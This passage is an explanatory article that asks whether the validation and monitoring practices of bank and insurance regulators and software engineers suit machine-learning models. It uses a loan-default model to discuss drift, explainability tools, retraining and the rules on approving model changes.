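# Are validation and monitoring methods from banking, insurance and software adequate for machine learning?

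## What banks and software engineers mean by validation and monitoring

Validation means critically checking whether a system performs as expected and where its limits lie. Monitoring means watching the system once it is in use. Banks and insurers have rules for both, written for the mathematical models they use to price loans and estimate losses, and they call the whole activity model-risk management. Software engineers developed their own versions for programs and online services. Both groups now apply their methods to machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from patterns in past data rather than written instructions. The methods rest on assumptions about what a model or a program is, and some of those assumptions don't hold for machine learning.

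### A loan model and the bank's checks on it

Suppose a bank lends to individuals. It knows each applicant's income, existing debts and recent missed payments, and it wants the probability that the applicant will default (stop repaying) within twelve months. An analyst takes the records of past borrowers, some of whom defaulted, and fits a formula to them. One standard choice is logistic regression:

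p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × debt + b₃ × missed payments

Here p is the predicted probability of default and the four b's are weights. The analyst picks the inputs and the shape of the formula, and a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded defaults and repayments most probable. More complex methods such as XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, contain far more adjustable numbers, also learned from the data. The bank then turns away applicants whose p is above some cutoff, or charges them more.

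Bank regulators would call a working version of that formula a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in force in the United States since April 2026, covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it, so a line of code that rejects applicants under eighteen is not a model.

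Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that the current text replaced, treated error and misuse as separate causes. An error might be a script that reads every blank income field as zero. Misuse might be a branch that takes a formula fitted to salaried employees and applies it to restaurant owners. Better mathematics would not prevent that misuse, so bank validation covers how a model is used as well as how it was built.

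Validation in this tradition has three parts. The first is conceptual soundness, which is whether a model's design, assumptions and data choices suit its purpose. A reviewer of the loan formula would ask why it has these inputs, whether default within twelve months is the right thing to predict for a five-year loan, and who is missing from the records. Missing people matter a lot in lending because a bank learns the outcome only for loans it granted. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes the recorded outcome as a proxy for credit risk rather than a direct measure of anyone's creditworthiness.

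Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. In back-testing, a common form, the analyst compares forecasts with results for a period that wasn't used to build the model. If 2,000 borrowers had an average predicted risk of 4%, about 80 should default. If 130 do, the model is underestimating risk. The bank should decide beforehand how large a gap calls for action. The comparison has to cover the same length of time as the forecast, so a twelve-month prediction takes twelve months to check, a wait known as the label delay.

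Ongoing monitoring covers the period after launch, when products, customers and market conditions change from those the analyst knew. If the model's performance declines, the bank may recalibrate it by rescaling its outputs, or redevelop it, starting again from the data.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the current guidance allows earlier use when there is an urgent business need, with closer monitoring or limits on use to compensate. All three parts depend on what regulators call effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise to see a problem, the independence to report it and the standing to get the model changed.

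### How engineers check ordinary software

The loan model is surrounded by a good deal of ordinary software, including the web form, the database and the code that calculates the monthly instalment. The instalment has a right answer that anyone can check against the terms of the loan. For 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 6% a year, with interest charged monthly, it is 304.22 dollars. A program's specification states what the program must do in each situation. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a technical report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) use "verification" for comparing a program with its specification and "validation" for checking whether the specification captures what people wanted. Bankers use "validation" for both checks.

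Engineers do most of this comparing through tests. A unit test feeds one small piece of code a known input and checks the result. For example, a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 6% annual interest must give a monthly payment of 304.22. Integration tests check that the pieces work when joined, and system tests run the whole assembly. After fixing a bug, engineers add a regression test that will catch it if it returns. Version control records every change to the code, and a build system reruns the tests whenever someone submits a change. Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter from the company's guidance for the engineers who keep its services running, says that a failing test generally proves a system is unreliable, but that passing does not prove the opposite.

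Because tests miss some faults, engineers also release software in stages. They give a new version (the canary) a small share of the traffic and compare it with the old version (the control). In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, the new version fails on 20% of requests. Because it receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises to only 1%, and engineers can roll back to the old version before most users notice.

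Engineers then watch the running service. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends that a team able to measure only four things measure how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full capacity. Engineers call such numbers metrics when they are added up or averaged over time. A log is a time-stamped message about an event, such as the arrival of an application at 14:02. A trace follows one request through every service it touches, from the web form to the database and back. OpenTelemetry is a set of tools for producing metrics, logs and traces. Its *Observability primer* describes all three as serving observability, the ability to work out from outside what a running system is doing and why.

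Google's engineers acknowledge that these methods rely on past behaviour, which predicts future reliability only if nothing about the site changes or if they can confidently describe every change. Meeting that condition is a reasonable aim for ordinary software because, in Google's experience, most incidents start with a push, meaning a change that somebody made to the program or its configuration. A team can therefore control most of the risk by controlling its pushes.

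### What differs when the behaviour is learned

The loan model has nothing that corresponds to 304.22. No document lists the right default probability for every combination of income, debt and missed payments, and if one did, the bank would not need a model. Without an explicit specification, Kroll and Berzins ask, "what does one validate or verify against?" The nearest thing to a specification is the choice of data and of the target used in fitting, and both leave the model's behaviour in any particular case implicit. Testers call a related difficulty the oracle problem, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes as not knowing the expected output for most inputs.

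Knowing whether an applicant defaulted only partly helps in judging the model's prediction. If an applicant with a predicted risk of 5% defaults, the model isn't necessarily wrong, since one in twenty such applicants should default. Showing that it is wrong requires outcomes from a large group of applicants. Engineers can still specify parts of the model's behavior, for instance that one more missed payment, all else equal, must never lower the predicted risk. Tests of this kind catch real faults, but they check only a small part of what the model does.

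A learned model can also go wrong without any error message. Suppose the firm that supplies the bank's income data switches from monthly to yearly figures. The formula accepts a number twelve times too large and returns a tiny probability of default in forty milliseconds. Response times, traffic, failures and capacity all look normal while the bank lends to people it should have refused. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that production systems built on machine learning fail "not with crashes, but through wrong decisions". In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), engineers picked their main problems with models in production, and silent failure came top, named by 19 participants.

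Ordinary software can also fail silently. Google counts a response as an error if it reports success but carries the wrong content, and warns that only an end-to-end test can detect this. Such a test is easy to write for a shop's website because the tester knows which shoes belong in the basket, but for the loan model the tester would need to know the right probability. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still does what its makers intended. A bank can therefore have excellent operational monitoring but almost no functionality monitoring.

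The instalment code will be as correct in ten years as it is today, but the loan model can become less accurate as employers, interest rates and borrowers' habits change. These changes don't pass through version control, so engineers can't release them in stages or roll them back. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework that the US standards institute published in January 2023, lists several such differences from traditional software. Training data may become outdated for the setting in which the model is used, and drift may require more frequent maintenance.

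Banks usually maintain a model by retraining it, which means running the fitting procedure again on newer records. This often restores accuracy, but it also replaces the model that the bank approved. When a programmer edits the instalment code, a reviewer can read the changed lines and judge what they affect. Retraining can change all the weights at once, and the new model may treat a given applicant quite differently even though the code, the inputs and the form of the formula have not changed.

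### Two measures of accuracy and two kinds of drift

Whether the loan model has lost accuracy depends on the measure used. One common measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random borrower who repaid. For example, if the model predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.10 for two borrowers who defaulted, and 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02 for three who repaid, the defaulter has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

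The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 5/6. A model should also be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities should agree with observed frequencies. Among applicants with a predicted risk of 5%, for example, about five in a hundred should default. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* notes that a model may rank applicants in nearly the same order while the true default probabilities shift. In a recession, defaults might double among safe and risky borrowers alike. The AUC would barely move, but a bank that sets its interest rates from the predicted probabilities would undercharge nearly everyone.

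Changes in the world reach a model by two main routes, and a little notation keeps them apart. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two factors as

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

Input drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases, while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, if the bank starts advertising to students, low incomes become more common among its applicants, but an applicant with a given income, debts and payment history is as risky as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if mortgage rates rise, people with the same income, debts and payment history may default more often.

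*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) uses "concept drift" only for cases where the inputs have not changed, whereas *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) applies it to any change in the data over time. The looser usage hides a difference in how soon a monitor can detect the change. A bank can see input drift the week it happens by comparing new applications with old ones, but pure concept drift leaves the applications unchanged, so the bank finds out only when borrowers default. Input drift can also cause errors even when the underlying relation holds, because the original records may have contained too few students, for example, for the formula to work well for them.

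Loan default predictions become less accurate as the data behind them age, though the size of the loss varies. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025) predicted 2022 defaults from earlier repayment records. Predictions based on 2018 data were markedly worse on every metric than those based on 2019 data. The researchers suspect concept drift, which is plausible, but input drift would also worsen scores on later borrowers, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the two. The loss was milder in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), where three default models each had a somewhat lower AUC on borrowers from a later period, but their ranking did not change.

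### Frozen, retrained and continuously updated models

The amount of drift a bank must tolerate depends on how often it refits its models. A frozen model keeps the weights it had when it was approved. Default models have traditionally been close to frozen, because developers build them on a fixed window of data and banks then use them for a long time with little change.

A periodically retrained model gets new weights on a schedule. In one set-up from *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), the model that scores 2015 loans is trained on loans issued from 2012 to 2014, and the 2016 model is trained on loans from 2013 to 2015. Some teams retrain only when a drift alarm goes off. Either way, replacing the model takes time, and *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that after the decision to retrain, the stale model keeps making predictions until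 the new one arrives.

A continuously updated model adjusts its weights as each new outcome or small batch of outcomes arrives. It has no separate releases after the first launch, and the version a reviewer examined on Monday may no longer be in use by Friday.

Refitting a model can improve its results. *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, compared a fixed model of loan default with a system that repeatedly rebuilt its model. By the twelfth production cycle on car loans, performance had improved by 3.1% and the system caught 9.2% more bad loans. Fresh data may not explain the whole gain, since the system also switched algorithms along the way. Frequent updating may help a model fit current conditions, but it also makes the bank's original approval a less accurate description of the model in use.

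### Four questions about adequacy

The borrowed methods are adequate for machine learning if they provide the four things that a bank, or anyone else relying on a model, needs from them.

*Does the method find a harmful fault before use?* For the loan model, this means catching the misread income field or the missing students when the only consequence is a delayed launch. A long validation file is evidence of this only if the checks would have given different results for a faulty model.

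*Does it detect deterioration in time?* An alarm that comes after the losses can't prevent them. How early it must come depends on the decision. A lender may have months to respond, while the team behind an online fraud model might have an afternoon.

When an approved model changes, someone has to decide whether the change is material, meaning large enough to need a fresh review, or too small to affect the approval. If the model has been retrained, they cannot decide this by reading the altered code.

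Both banks and software engineers try to make sure that a finding reaches someone who will act on it. Banks do this through effective challenge, and engineers through rules for alerts. Under Google's rules, an alert should interrupt a person only if that person can do something about it. Google's team for Bigtable, a storage service, once had so many alerts that it often missed the problems affecting users. With AI systems, it can be unclear even what the plan is once a monitor has detected an anomaly, which was one complaint at workshops that Rao and colleagues held in 2025.

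## What bank model-risk rules require of machine learning

US bank regulators issued general guidance on model risk in April 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 version. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin on the replacement. All three agencies issued the 2026 version. Bankers call the two versions SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve letters that carried them. Neither has a chapter on machine learning, so banks have to work out how they apply to learned models from clauses about models in general.

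### What the 2011 guidance asked for

Suppose the bank wants to replace its logistic regression with XGBoost. Under the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, the developers should document the new model's design, theory and logic, and generally support them with published research and sound industry practice. They should compare the model with alternatives and test it on extreme inputs to find where it stops working. They should also run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly and checking that the output changes by about as much as they expect.

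Sensitivity analysis only requires being able to run the model, so it transfers easily to machine learning, but the results are harder to interpret there. A decision tree splits borrowers at fixed points, so an applicant who earns $29,999 may get a noticeably different prediction from one who earns $30,001. The 2011 guidance treats an unexpectedly large response to a small change in inputs as a possible sign of instability. Some jumps are inevitable in a model made of trees, so the reviewer has to decide which ones matter.

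Reviewers should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the outcome of the review. The agencies warned against leaving criticism to the model's users. Lending managers, for example, are less likely to challenge a result that works in their favour, and they may conclude that model risk is low just because the decisions look good for the bank. The guidance therefore called for control staff with the authority to restrict a model's use. It also suggested looking for evidence of a validator's influence in records of cases where the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of what validation found.

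After launch, the bank should keep checking that the inputs are accurate, complete and consistent with the model's purpose. If run soon enough, that check would catch a data supplier's switch from monthly to yearly income figures. The bank should also track overrides, cases in which a loan officer reverses the model's decision. The model probably needs revision if officers override it often or if their overrides consistently improve on its decisions.

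For models with long forecast horizons, the agencies wanted banks to supplement the full back-test with early-warning measures that start soon after launch. For a model that predicts default within twelve months, one such measure might be the share of borrowers who miss their first instalment. Banks should review every model at least once a year, and the agencies considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at some fixed interval.

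### What the agencies changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter accompanying the new text, attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. The OCC (2026) also presented it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. The new text is much shorter than the old one and requires less of banks.

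The 2026 definition of a model is narrower than the 2011 one, which covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The new definition covers only "complex" methods and drops mathematical theories, along with techniques and assumptions. The agencies don't define "complex", so a bank could argue that a logistic regression with four weights is too simple to count, even if it decides every loan application the bank receives. XGBoost would be hard to exclude as too simple, and a footnote includes AI models of its kind anyway.

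The exclusion of spreadsheet arithmetic is also new. The 2011 text described user-built spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. A model like the one JPMorgan staff ran through spreadsheets before the bank's 2012 trading loss would still count, because its method is complex even when run in a spreadsheet.

The 2011 guidance applied to banks of every size, with less expected of small ones. The Federal Reserve's current text is "expected to be most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also cover a smaller bank that has many models, complex models, or activities beyond traditional community banking. A regional lender that buys a machine-learning credit score and uses it for all its consumer loans could plausibly meet that description, but the lender would make the initial judgment.

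The agencies kept effective challenge in the new text but dropped the statement that validators should generally have had no part in building or using the model. They now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 text already judged independence by actions and outcomes as well as by reporting lines, so this change is smaller than it looks. The agencies also removed the warning about self-interested users but kept the encouragement to engage with them. For example, managers who see a retrained model's results every day may have little reason to complain if it starts approving more loans.

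The guidance also no longer calls for an annual review. Timing now depends on the model's purpose and method, the available data, and how often and how much the model changes. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation. A fixed interval never suited machine learning very well, because a year is far too long for a fraud model and may be needlessly short for a stable, low-stakes model. A schedule based on risk could be an improvement, but the old minimum did protect against banks putting off reviews indefinitely.

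Another omission matters more for models that banks retrain. The 2011 guidance called for banks to validate material changes, and to validate any redeveloped model before using it. The 2026 text omits this. It lists the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that affect when a bank validates, and otherwise leaves the decision to the bank.

For purchased models, the 2011 guidance told banks to require the vendor to provide evidence of the product's design, test results and limitations. Banks were also to expect the vendor to monitor the product, and were to have their own plan in case it became unavailable. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking, which means comparing the model with other models or data. The 2026 text acknowledges that a bank might not receive the code, data or method. It still describes understanding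 the model's conceptual soundness, design and development data as sound practice, but doesn't explain how a bank can do this if the vendor refuses to help.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a UK survey in which half the firms had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because third parties supplied the models. US regulators are working on separate guidance about third-party risk, and in November they extended the public comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

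The agencies say that the 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) limits this to non-compliance "alone". Under a footnote in the guidance, supervisors may still act against legal violations, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank doesn't monitor its loan model therefore can't object merely because the guidance recommends monitoring. The examiner would have to show that the lack of monitoring is an unsafe practice, which is easier after losses have occurred.

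### Conceptual soundness when nobody can read the model

A reviewer can check whether the sign and size of each weight in a logistic regression make sense. For example, more debt should raise the predicted risk. An XGBoost model might add up several hundred trees with thousands of split points, and no theory of lending explains why a tree splits at an income of $31,400. The 2011 guidance expects models to be supported by theory and published research, which is hard to apply to such a model.

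In the 2026 guidance, the agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

Bank model-risk rules don't define a measure of interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how far a human can understand a model's inner workings, and "explainability" for how far a human can understand why it produced a particular output. NIST uses the two words roughly the other way round. Many of the tools that banks use give reasons for outputs by probing a finished model from outside.

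SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the average applicant has a predicted risk of 4%. For one applicant, the prediction is 6% given only her debt, 9% given only her missed payments, and 14% given both. Adding her debt first raises the prediction by 2 points, and adding it second raises it by 5, from 9% to 14%. SHAP therefore credits debt with the average, 3.5 points. Missed payments get 6.5 points, the average of 5 and 8. The two contributions add up to 10 points, the gap between this applicant and the average one. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order of adding them. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion orders, so in practice the software uses shortcuts or only a sample of the orders.

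LIME, another common tool, alters the applicant's details slightly, runs the model on the altered versions and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. For example, it might show that the bank would have lent to a rejected applicant if she had earned $45,000 instead of $30,000.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses of these tools. An explanation may not match how the model reached its output, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. An explanation that holds for one set of borrowers may fail for a broader population. A misleading explanation can look plausible, and no generally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete. This is a serious problem for validation, because a bank can eventually check a model's predictions against actual defaults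 but has no comparable outcome for checking its explanations.

Explanation tools such as SHAP can still catch some faults. If the loan model relied heavily on the reference number printed on each application, SHAP would probably show it, and a competent reviewer would stop the launch. But SHAP only describes how the model behaves. It wouldn't show whether a pattern learned from old records will hold for next year's borrowers, or that students are missing from those records.

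Benchmarking can miss the same fault. If the bank compares XGBoost with a logistic regression fitted to the same records, the missing students are absent from both models' training data, and the two may agree closely. The 2011 guidance warned that a good match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The 2026 text suggests the comparison but omits the warning. A benchmark built from different data, such as a credit bureau's, would be a stronger check. Neither substitute fully replaces a theoretical justification, which gives a reason to expect the learned relation to hold outside the data.

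US examiners had somewhat more guidance until April 2026, when the OCC withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The handbook told examiners to consider whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. For models whose conceptual soundness was difficult to evaluate, it also told them to judge whether the level of explainability suited the use.

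Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who reviewed the 2011 US text and a draft of Canada's rule, point out that existing guidelines require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Opaque models in important uses tend to get high risk ratings, and a high rating brings stricter requirements.

The paper proposes letting a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, some of them run by outsiders, and circuit breakers that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions. In high-impact uses, it would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could limit opaque methods to certain types of exposure or set a minimum for the capital figures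 they produce.

Under the waiver, monitoring has to make up for what validation couldn't establish. This is reasonable for a fraud model whose errors come to light within days, but much less so for a loan model whose errors take a year to appear. The performance condition may also rule out many candidates, since Canada's bank regulator and the Global Risk Institute argue in a 2023 report, cited in the paper, that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones.

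### What footnote 3 leaves out

The third footnote of the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions through tools or other software. The agencies say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote applies the guidance's principles to traditional statistical and quantitative models and to non-generative, non-agentic AI models.

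The rules therefore cover XGBoost, a neural network that scores loan applications, and an anomaly detector that flags suspicious payments. They exclude a chatbot that drafts letters to borrowers and an agent that gathers and files an applicant's documents. The bank is supposed to use its own risk-management and governance practices to determine the controls on those excluded systems.

The agencies define neither excluded category, and real systems often combine covered and excluded models. Suppose a language model reads applicants' bank statements and passes an income figure to XGBoost. The guidance covers XGBoost and treats input quality as a source of model risk, so the bank has a reason to check the income figures, but it has no guidance on validating the language model that produced them.

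In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model-risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI.

### Canada keeps AI inside the rules

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) defines models more broadly. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers, in proportion to their size and risk. Its definition of a model includes "AI/ML methods" and requires only that a model process data and "generate results", whereas both US texts refer to quantitative estimates. The guideline has no exclusion for generative AI, and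 the definition of AI that it borrows from the OECD lists content among the possible outputs. A chatbot can therefore count as a model under E-23 but fall outside the US guidance. A bank may exempt a model from most of the requirements if it judges the risk negligible, but it needs a robust process for approving and tracking such exemptions.

OSFI says a model should be independently reviewed when it is new or has been modified, including by a change to its parameters. Material errors, drift, breached thresholds and significant changes in the data, such as a new source or an altered definition, should also prompt a review. The income supplier's switch to yearly figures would count as an altered definition, but it would prompt a review only if someone noticed it. Periodic reviews continue on a schedule that depends on the model's risk rating.

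The guideline is also fairly specific about what happens after a finding. A reviewer reports to an approver, who can allow or refuse the model's use. The bank needs escalation procedures and contingency plans for a model that deteriorates or fails. Its inventory must record each significant model's version, latest review and monitoring status, so an auditor could check whether the version in use is the one that was reviewed. Approvers still have considerable discretion, since they may accept a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating measures or if the people involved justify using it.

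OSFI asks reviewers to assess whether a model's outputs are explainable enough for its intended use, and asks model owners to consider alternative controls for "black box approaches". This resembles the US position, except that OSFI requires the bank to set explainability requirements during development.

OSFI goes further than the US agencies in recognising models that change themselves. It says monitoring should include processes for handling "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model alters its own weights, but it doesn't describe those processes. Taken literally, the guideline's review triggers mean that any change of parameters should prompt a review, so a model that updated its weights after every batch of repayments would always be under review. OSFI presumably doesn't intend this, because it also tells banks to set their own criteria for material modifications.

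### Britain, the euro area and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its model-risk principles for banks, SS1/23, in May 2023. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the PRA counts a lack of explainability as part of what makes a model complex, so an opaque model is likely to get a higher risk rating. Banks should also make sure that users understand a model's merits and limitations. In April 2025 the Bank of England, which includes the PRA, noted that complex AI models may update automatically as new data become available, but it did not settle which updates need approval.

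The European Central Bank's guide to internal models covers a narrower class, the models that banks use to calculate their required capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat it as a transposition of international standards from the Basel Committee, which has long been wary of opacity. In a 2001 consultation paper, the Committee wrote that a "black box" that bank staff don't understand well gives no confidence in a bank's estimates of default. Dutch supervisors pointed out in 2024 that AI models might fail the requirement for "plausible and intuitive" results even when their unintuitive results are more accurate. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has still used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

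In its principles for the use of AI in finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, asks firms to give people a way to query and appeal AI-driven decisions about them. These queries and appeals could help a bank find faults as well as treat people fairly, because a rejected applicant may notice a misread income before a validator does. The authority observed in 2024 that firms lacked established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI or assessing their fairness.

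### Do the rules assume a static model?

The monitoring clauses in model-risk rules allow for models that change, so the common criticism that the rules assume a model never changes is wrong as stated. The 2011 guidance said that banks regularly adjust models to take in new data or because performance has deteriorated. However, the clauses vary in how firmly they call for action and in what kind of change they cover.

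| Event | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 | Canada, E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes stay outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" | Review, with escalation |
| Customers or markets change before outcomes arrive | Monitoring must assess whether the model needs adjusting or replacing | Monitoring assesses performance; the bank's policy decides the response | Drift or a significant data change prompts a review |
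| The bank retrains the model on newer records | Independent review of a recalibration; validation of a material change or redevelopment | No specific trigger | Changed parameters prompt a review |
| The model updates its own weights | No specific trigger, but banks must log and control changes to code | No specific trigger | Monitoring must include processes for this |

All three texts give banks some basis for acting when a frozen model's performance declines. None specifies a monitoring statistic, threshold or interval, so two banks with the same model and customers could both comply yet raise an alarm months apart.

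Retraining is harder to classify. It keeps the model's design, as recalibration does, but it can change every weight, as redevelopment can. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank could reasonably argue that retraining should get the same lighter treatment as recalibration.

The Federal Reserve's 2011 text also recommended testing the original and adjusted models side by side against actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. The label delay makes this test slow for the loan model. A bank that retrains monthly will have produced twelve newer models by the time January's borrowers have complete outcomes. The bank can shorten the wait by testing on past borrowers whose outcomes it already knows. But for a fair test, it has to leave the most recent of those borrowers out of the training data, which removes the records that made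 retraining worthwhile.

Under the 2011 rule, banks were to ensure that only approved parties could change a model's code, and to log every change. A self-updating model's weights can change while its code stays the same, so a bank could follow the rule even if no one had approved the weights in use.

The older guidance therefore allowed for change, but it relied on a person deciding on each change and someone else having time to review it. Yearly refits leave enough time for that review, but monthly refits may not. When a model updates continuously, nobody decides on the individual changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators need to specify what counts as a change to an AI model. The OSFI guideline, published the same month as their paper, leaves banks to define this themselves.

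## How insurers and their regulators check models

Insurers use models to set premiums and to calculate how much capital they need to survive a bad year. European supervisors approve the capital models, and US state regulators review many of the pricing models. US actuaries have a professional duty to check the models they work with. Regulators have since added rules for AI to these arrangements.

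Suppose a motor insurer has a model that predicts what each policyholder will cost in claims over the next year, using inputs such as the driver's age, car, neighbourhood and past accidents. The insurer wants to retrain the model every month on the latest claims. The steps it must take first depend on where it operates and what it uses the predictions for.

### Capital models under Solvency II

Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' financial strength, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb a year's losses with 99.5% probability, or in all but the worst year in 200. The insurer can calculate that amount with a standard formula or, if supervisors approve, with its own internal model. The claims-cost model comes under these rules only if its predictions feed the internal model.

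An insurer with an approved model must validate it regularly, using much the same checks as a bank, including comparing the model's results with experience. If validation shows that the model no longer meets the law's standards, the insurer must change it as soon as possible. This requirement is firmer than the 2026 US bank guidance, under which an adjustment "may be warranted".

Comparison with experience does little to check the capital figure. If the model is right and years are independent, the chance of ten years without a loss above the figure is 0.995^10, or about 95%. If the true chance of such a loss is 2% a year, four times what the model implies, the chance of ten years without one is still 0.98^10, or about 82%. A decade of good results therefore hardly distinguishes a sound model from a dangerous one. Validators have to rely on the theory behind the model, and a learned model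 has less theory behind it. The claims-cost model is much easier to test, because thousands of policies produce outcomes every year.

Under Solvency II, supervisors approve an insurer's policy for changing its internal model along with the model itself. Article 115, which appears in *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models* from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), requires the policy to specify which changes are minor and which are major. Insurers always need supervisors' prior approval for major changes and for changes to the policy itself, but not for minor changes.

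An insurer can't avoid approval by splitting a large change into small ones. Under the EU's rules on approval procedure, in the copy on Eurlexa, a combination of minor changes can count as a major change. Suppose an insurer's policy treats any change in required capital of more than 10% as major. Monthly refits that each raise required capital by 1% would together pass that limit at the tenth refit, since 1.01^10 is about 1.105. The insurer would have to apply for approval before using that version. It would also need to decide in its policy whether a rise in one month and a fall in the next cancel out.

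Supervisors must decide within six months of receiving a complete application. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which then applied Solvency II, expected insurers to make no more than one such application a year in most circumstances, according to Life Insurance International. One application could cover several major changes. The PRA (2018) applied the same expectations to a single major change and to an accumulation of minor ones.

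The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Internal model change policy* (2018) called for a robust process for classifying changes on the borderline between minor and major, and made executives responsible for signing off major ones. Insurers also had to send the regulator a quarterly summary of changes. A monthly refit that the insurer classed as minor could therefore be in use for up to three months before the regulator learned of it.

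### Pricing models that US insurers file

US states regulate insurance prices, usually requiring that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In some states, the regulator must approve a price plan before the insurer can use it. Others let the insurer use a plan as soon as it is filed, or file it after use begins, and some require no filing.

Most car and home insurers base their plans on a generalized linear model (GLM), the family that includes logistic regression. In a common version for claims costs, the prediction is

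expected cost = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are a policyholder's characteristics and the b's are the fitted weights. Because adding exponents is the same as multiplying, the insurer can turn the formula into a base cost and a list of factors. If the base is $600, the factor for young drivers is 1.5 and the factor for low mileage is 0.8, a young driver with low mileage has an expected cost of $720. The insurer puts the factors in a rating manual and files it, with the model as supporting evidence.

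The insurer's staff can refit the model whenever they like, but premiums don't change until the insurer files new factors.

State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which in 2021 adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models. The paper is guidance, and each state keeps its own law. A draft manual from the NAIC (2025) includes the paper and checklists for newer kinds of model.

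Reviewers who ask the NAIC's questions would catch many faults before a model is used. They find out whether the insurer looked at its validation data before training was finished, which would make the test too easy. They compare predictions with actual results, in some states using only that state's data. They also look for variables that passed a statistical test by luck. If an insurer tries 1,000 useless variables, about one should reach a p-value of 0.001 by chance, so the reviewer may want to know which other variables the insurer tried.

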